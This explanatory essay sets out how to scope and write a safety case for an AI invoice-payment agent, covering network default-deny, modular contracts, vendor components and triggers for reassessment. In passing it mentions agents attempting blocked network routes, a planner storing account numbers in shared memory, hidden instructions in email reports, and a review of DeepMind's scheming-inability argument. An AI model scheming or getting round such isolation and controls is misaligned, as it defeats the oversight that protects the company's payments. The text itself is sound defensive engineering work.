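Errors in firewall rules are also common. The computer scientist Avishai Wool studied corporate firewalls in 2004 and again in 2010. He found poor configurations both times, with more errors in more complicated sets of rules. These studies predate most cloud networks, but the link between complexity and errors is a concern if operators add an exception to the rules each time an agent needs a new tool.

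Segmentation can still be useful. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The evidence supports only the conclusion that a diagram or a certificate is weak proof of isolation.

### Making the network enforce the graph

Supporters of connection rules have a good reply to incomplete lists, which is that the company can configure its network to refuse every unlisted connection. Engineers call this default-deny. Nobody then has to discover all the connections an agent might attempt, because unlisted ones fail.

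The main advantage of blocking everything the rules do not allow is that a missing rule stops legitimate work instead of leaving a security hole. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model wrote security rules for agents and produced only about 71% of the rules needed. If a company needs 100 rules and its model misses 29, a network that blocks by default will stop 29 legitimate actions, and staff will probably complain the same week. A network that allows everything the rules do not forbid would instead have 29 holes that the company may never notice.

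Some of the evidence above supports default-deny. OpenAI's outbound controls stopped the agent that tried the direct route. AgentBound's containers stopped tool servers from contacting unapproved addresses and added almost no delay. Codex's container shows that a widely used product can start with no network access, although Wang and colleagues describe such defaults as obstructive. People who find them obstructive are likely to add exceptions, and the remaining danger comes from those exceptions.

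A network also changes after it is set up. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can together create a gap, even if each looked harmless when it was made. The company is building tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly and check that the important restrictions still hold. It has not published results, so outsiders cannot yet judge how many gaps the tools find or miss.

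OpenAI now puts two separate layers of network controls around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster. If the same program generates the rules for both, one mistake could open both, so an assessor should ask who configures each layer and from what source.

Outside partners need the same checks. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the misconfigured environment from the British institute's deliberate use of the internet. A contract with a tool vendor could make the same distinction by listing the outside connections the vendor intends to make, so that the company can test whether any others work.

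Automatic testing is practical for a system as small as the invoice agent. Its ten components have $10 \times 9 = 90$ possible one-way connections between them, and it needs only 12. Before each run, a test program could try the other 78 and try to contact an outside address from every component that should be offline. If any attempt succeeded, the program would not start the planner.

Such a program would catch an error like Irregular's within minutes. It would not detect that the planner had saved an account number in the shared memory, or that a permitted service would forward requests to the internet. Both happen along arrows the company has approved, so the company would also have to test what can travel along each of the 12 arrows.

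## Writing the boundary into a safety case

Deciding that a component is in scope doesn't settle how much the company must prove about it. Under the strictest form of the connection rule, every component that can reach the sensitive zone must meet the zone's requirements. The marketing agent would then need the same access controls, change reviews and attack tests as the payment service, because it can write a note that the planner reads.

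### Full and graded inheritance

Full inheritance of this kind protects mainly against errors of judgement, because nobody has to estimate how much harm the marketing agent could do and risk underestimating it. It also leaves attackers no weakly defended component to start from.

Full inheritance can be very expensive, and some components cannot comply at all. If the zone's requirements allow only named staff to write to a component, the inbox fails, because it exists to receive mail from strangers. If a reviewer must be able to check the code line by line, anything containing a language model fails. The company would have to separate these components from the money or stop using them. Full inheritance also gives teams a reason to keep components off the list. A team might call a component's connection temporary, define the zone so narrowly that the ledger falls outside it, or count five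 programs as one component and submit one set of evidence.

Under graded inheritance, a component's requirements depend on how much harm it could contribute to, as they do with safety integrity levels. The company can concentrate on the components that could contribute to the most harm, but it has to analyse every component and repeat the analysis when the system changes. Teams can also negotiate the grades. A team with a deadline will argue that its agent needs only light requirements because it has never misbehaved, and a reviewer will find that hard to disprove.

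Grades are harder to game if they depend on what the rest of the system assumes about a component. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, points out that engineers can sometimes show that one aircraft function stays safe whatever another function does, even if the other appears to act maliciously. They then need no evidence about how the other function behaves. Applied to the invoice agent, this suggests three grades:

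- **Full:** payments are safe only if the component does its whole job correctly.
- **Partial:** payments are safe only if the component has one or two named properties, such as records that nobody can alter.
- **Interface-only:** payments are safe whatever the component does, so the company needs evidence only about the controls at its boundary.

Even with a good record, a team could get a lower grade only by changing the design so that less depended on its component.

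### Safety cases in modules

For this to work, somebody has to write the assumptions down where others can check them. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, worked out a way to do so for aircraft in which several functions share computers. Engineers had traditionally written one safety case for one fixed configuration, so a change to any part often meant reassessing the whole. Kelly divided the case into modules, each with a published interface that lists:

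- the claims that the module supports
- the evidence it uses and the conditions under which its argument holds
- the claims that it needs some other module to support
- anything it borrows from a particular module.

Two modules fit together if one supports a claim the other needs and their evidence and conditions are consistent. For example, a module that assumes a temperature of 10–20°C does not fit one that assumes 20–30°C. Kelly admits that consistency is much harder to check in practice, because different analyses describe the same system in different ways. When the modules do fit, the engineers record the match in a contract. They can later rewrite one module without re-examining the others, as long as it still meets the contract.

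Contracts require engineers to state how the parts of a split safety case depend on each other, which partly addresses the objection by Feakins and colleagues that the parts are not independent. But Kelly warns that sound modules do not guarantee a sound case. The engineers also need modules about how the components interact, including one showing that the components do not accidentally interfere with each other.

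Contracts can also be circular. Suppose the claim in the planner's module is that the planner pays correctly as long as the email subagent's reports contain no hidden instructions, and the claim in the subagent's module is that its reports are harmless as long as the planner ignores any instructions in them. Each claim satisfies the other's assumption, yet nobody has shown that either component stops an attack. Rushby notes that such reasoning needs care for this reason.

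Rushby adds that contracts must cover failures as well as normal operation. He ranks what each component guarantees on a scale where 0 is normal and higher numbers are worse. If $f(c)$ is the severity of component $c$'s own faults and $g(d)$ is the level that each neighbour $d$ delivers, then $c$ must deliver

$$g(c) \le \max\Big(f(c),\ \max_{d}\, g(d)\Big).$$

A failure must not get worse as it spreads. Suppose level 1 means that a component shuts down safely, and level 2 means that it allows an unapproved payment. If the clerk's approval system goes offline, the mediator may stop paying invoices, but it must not start paying unapproved ones. The payment service that went ahead with payments whenever its fraud checker took more than 30 seconds would break this rule.

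Contracts work only if components cannot affect each other in ways that the contracts leave out. Rushby's example in *Compositional Certification* is Concorde, whose tyres had an ordinary mechanical interface with the aircraft. A disintegrating tyre could also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, a hazard that no study of the normal interface would have revealed. Rushby therefore requires that components have no way to interact outside their known interfaces, even if an untrusted component is malicious. For an agent system, this requires segmentation, so a company that uses contracts still has to trace and block connections.

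Modular cases also take effort to maintain. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) reports that assurance cases for complex systems easily become too difficult to develop and keep up to date. It proposes a method that lets specialists write modules together without learning the theory of contracts. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) assigns one module to each guarantee. Under that approach, an interface-only component would need no module of its own, because nothing depends on a guarantee from it.

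### Parts that the company cannot inspect

Suppose the company replaces its email subagent with a vendor's product and cannot see the model, the prompts or the code. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe a similar case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). A fictional robot maker uses Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code. Its safety case covers the agent as configured, with its permissions and controls, and treats the model itself as part of the environment. If the company moves to a newer model, the agent is no longer allowed to add code to the product until somebody revalidates the system.

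A vendor's safety case would help, but Barrett and colleagues report that the developers of the most advanced models do not supply one that customers can build on. Google DeepMind has published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The argument relied partly on human oversight inside Google, which a customer does not get with the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that DeepMind also did not specify whether "AI model" included the surrounding software, memory and tools. The reviewers drew their own diagram of the system, with eleven components, and found that DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model.

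Barrett and colleagues want developers to provide the conditions under which their safety claims hold, the known ways the model can fail or be attacked, and test results for an identified version. Suppliers of safety-critical parts for factories, cars and railways already state conditions of use.

Meanwhile, the company can write a contract that requires very little of the vendor. The typed field that accepts only the number of an unpaid invoice would work for the vendor's subagent too. If the vendor's service fails, invoices can go to the clerk.

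This approach fails when the safety case requires a vendor to keep data private or to give true answers. The vendor's subagent reads every invoice, and no check on its replies can show that the vendor keeps the contents private. The company would need a commitment from the vendor, with evidence, or would have to withhold the sensitive parts. A format check also can't detect a false answer. If staff use a vendor's tool server to confirm that a bank account belongs to a supplier, a wrong "yes" looks the same as a right one. The safety case would have to cover the server unless staff also confirmed the account another way, such as by calling a number already on file.

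*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further by requiring an uninspected agent to attach a mathematical proof to each tool call, showing that the call keeps to the agreed limits. A trusted program checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip and obtain a visa. The agent can commit at most €2,000 and can send the passport only to the consulate. It never receives the passport's contents.

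The limits hold even if the agent is hostile, but they depend on assumptions about everything else, such as the assumption that a payment provider accepts instructions only from the trusted program. Ciliberto and colleagues sort these assumptions by whether the parties prove them, make a named party responsible for them, reduce the risk that they fail, or accept that risk. If the provider changes its access policy, the parties can trace which contracts relied on the old one. A computer has checked the main theorems, but the paper leaves open whether agents can find the proofs at an acceptable cost in everyday use.

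### Recording what the agent may do

A reviewer also needs to know which powers the company meant to delegate. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose an Agentic Delegation Policy that records an agent's purpose, authority, memory, coordination with others, assurance and future changes. The authority part has three tiers, which the company might fill in for the planner as follows:

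- **Autonomous:** look up what the company owes, and ask for payment of an invoice that the clerk has approved.
- **Advisory:** propose an invoice for the clerk to approve.
- **Prohibited:** change a supplier's bank details, or give another component access to payments.

The memory part could ban storing account numbers in the shared memory. Saving one would then be a clear breach, even if the planner used only permitted connections.

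Arora and colleagues developed the policy with advice from two experienced practitioners and illustrated it with two examples, but have not yet tested it on real systems. The policy has two weaknesses as evidence about scope. A company may put parts of it in prompts, so the company should name the code that enforces each prohibition. The tiers also record permissions rather than authority, so the company still needs the graph to find components such as the marketing agent.

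Arora and colleagues also want teams to justify using an agent at all before they write the policy. Once a clerk has approved an invoice and fixed the account number, an ordinary scheduled program could request the payment. The company could keep the agent for reading invoices and answering questions but remove the planner from the payment route.

### Ten components under four rules

The four middle columns of the table below apply the scoping rules to the original invoice agent. The grades are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones. They assume that the company has adopted the restricted payment capability, with account numbers taken from the separate supplier record and fixed at approval, and that the payment service accepts calls only from the mediator. The clerk logs in through the identity service.

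| Component | Connection | Authority | Flow | Hazard | Grade after redesign | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | In | In | In | In | Full | It moves the money |
| Supplier ledger | In | In | In | In | Interface-only | It no longer supplies account numbers |
| Planner agent | In | In | In | In | Interface-only | It can request only approved payments |
| Identity service | In | In | In | In | Full | An attacker who controlled it could pose as the clerk |
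| Log server | In | Out | In for leaks only | In | Partial | Staff need unaltered records to notice a wrong payment |
| Email subagent | Depends on planner | In | In | In | Interface-only | It can affect payments only through the planner |
| Inbox | Depends on planner | In | In | In | Interface-only | The design already assumes that strangers write to it |
| Shared memory | Depends on planner | In | In | In | Interface-only | The mediator never reads it |
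| Marketing agent | Depends on planner | In | In | In | Interface-only | It can affect payments only through the memory and the planner |
| Staff wiki | Out | Out | Out | In | Partial | Staff need the correct procedure for changing bank details |

The redesign adds three components that need full requirements: the mediator, the supplier record and the clerk's approval system. That would bring the number of components needing full evidence to five. Under full inheritance, the original design could have needed full evidence for nine, three of which contain language models. None of the five contains one, so engineers could test them by ordinary methods. The case must also cover the clerk, the staff who register suppliers and the procedure they follow.

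### The scope argument

The company can now state its scope decision as a claim that a reviewer could disprove. The top claim might be: "Until 31 March, no excluded component can cause a payment to an account that staff have not verified for that supplier." The excluded components are the six with interface-only requirements, since the company makes no claim about how they behave. If a fraudster tricks staff into verifying the wrong account, the top claim still holds, and the main safety case must cover the fraud.

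Four sub-claims support the top claim. In safety engineering, a defeater is a finding that would undermine a claim. Writing one beside each sub-claim gives the reviewer something specific to look for.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory is complete | Settings, network records and lists of credentials agree; a hazard analysis covers people and procedures | Anything that can affect a payment and is not on the list |
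| Excluded components have no path around the mediator | The network refuses every unlisted connection; testers who fully control each excluded component cannot bypass the mediator or change the supplier record | The payment service accepts a call from anything except the mediator |
| The mediator works as specified | Code review, attack tests, and tests with the approval system switched off | A payment to an account other than the approved one, or a flaw in the specification |
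| Changes trigger review | Change records, and test changes that reviewers plant without warning | A relevant change that went live without review |

The inventory claim is the hardest to support, because nobody can list what they have missed. In *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby distinguishes overlooked interfaces, such as components affecting each other through the physical equipment they control, from unintended ones, such as those that arise from shared resources or faults. The staff wiki resembles the first kind, because it affects payments through people. The shared limit on model requests, which let the marketing agent's workload block a fraud check, is an example of the second. *AGENTSAFE* recommends drawing on code, settings and documentation to build the inventory, but these might not show that staff rely on a wiki page.

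Two teams working separately could give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose one team finds 12 routes to the money and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. Together they have found 14. If each team was equally likely to find any route, and their searches were independent, the estimated total is

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15,$$

which suggests that they missed about one. The true number may well be higher, because both teams will tend to miss the same obscure routes.

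The mediator's specification needs as much scrutiny as its code. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a hotel booking record, which could mean either that the hotel confirmed the room or that the room is still available to the guest. If the hotel then cancels, the record stays the same, but only the first meaning is still true. An approved account number is ambiguous in the same way. If the supplier changes banks after the clerk approves the invoice, the mediator could follow its specification and still pay an account that the supplier no longer owns. It should compare the number with the supplier record again just before paying, and refuse to pay if they differ.

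The top claim also needs all four sub-claims to hold, so small doubts add up. If $p_i$ is the reviewer's confidence in sub-claim $i$, then however the doubts are related,

$$P(\text{all four hold}) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{4} (1 - p_i).$$

A reviewer who is 95% confident in each of the four can be sure of only 80% confidence in all of them together. Guaranteeing 95% overall would require almost 99% confidence in each. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes using this kind of bound for agent systems in which one layer is a language model.

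### When to reopen the scope

The fourth sub-claim matters more for agents than for most equipment. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the changes. An agent's tools, prompts and model can all change within a week. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that a vendor may update a model without giving the customer control over the update or even notice of it.

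Lee and colleagues build on the idea of dynamic safety cases, which Cârlan and colleagues proposed for frontier AI in 2024. They link claims to live measurements and give a pattern for arguing that a system remains acceptably safe after an update. The developer shows that the update followed a controlled process, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that measurements in use stay within limits set in advance. This works for gradual changes in performance, but a new route to the payment service might not affect any measurement until somebody used it. The company therefore also needs a list of events that reopen the scope:

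- **A new tool** reopens the inventory and the no-path claim, because the tool may bring in outside text or provide another route to the money.
- **A new credential** reopens the no-path claim, even if the list of components stays the same.
- **A new kind of data in memory** can enlarge the sensitive zone, as the saved account number did.
- **A model update** means that the company must repeat its attack tests on the mediator.

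Kelly separates changes that affect one module from those that affect several modules or most of the safety case. Replacing the planner's model is close to a local change, because after the redesign no other module relies on the planner's good behaviour. But a more capable model might find a flaw in the mediator that its predecessor could not, so the testers should use the new model to attack the mediator. A credential that works directly on the payment service is much more serious than a model update, because it undermines the assumption behind all six exclusions.

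Software can detect some of these events. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which checks an agent's tool calls against contracts and distinguishes a broken guarantee from a failed assumption. In the paper's refund example, the agent guarantees to stay within an authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid authorisations. If the agent exceeds the limit, the agent is faulty, but if the authorisations are invalid, the safety case no longer describes the real system and the company should reopen the scope.

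No monitor will catch everything, so the safety case also needs an expiry date and must state clearly which versions it covers. DeepMind's argument applied to "immediate successors" of its model within four months, but the reviewers objected that it gave no measurable limits. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends keeping a versioned argument that records its assumptions, approved scope, owners and conditions that would invalidate it.

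If every event led to a full review, staff would soon find reasons not to report events. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a process that takes less work, in which a change reopens only the claims it affects. Engineers rank those claims by their importance to safety and how much work new evidence would take, rerun automated checks where they can, and save manual review for the difficult claims. A new tool for the marketing agent might need only an automatic connection test. If somebody issues a new credential for the payment service, the company should stop automatic payments and have staff pay urgent invoices by hand until a reviewer has traced everything that could use the credential.
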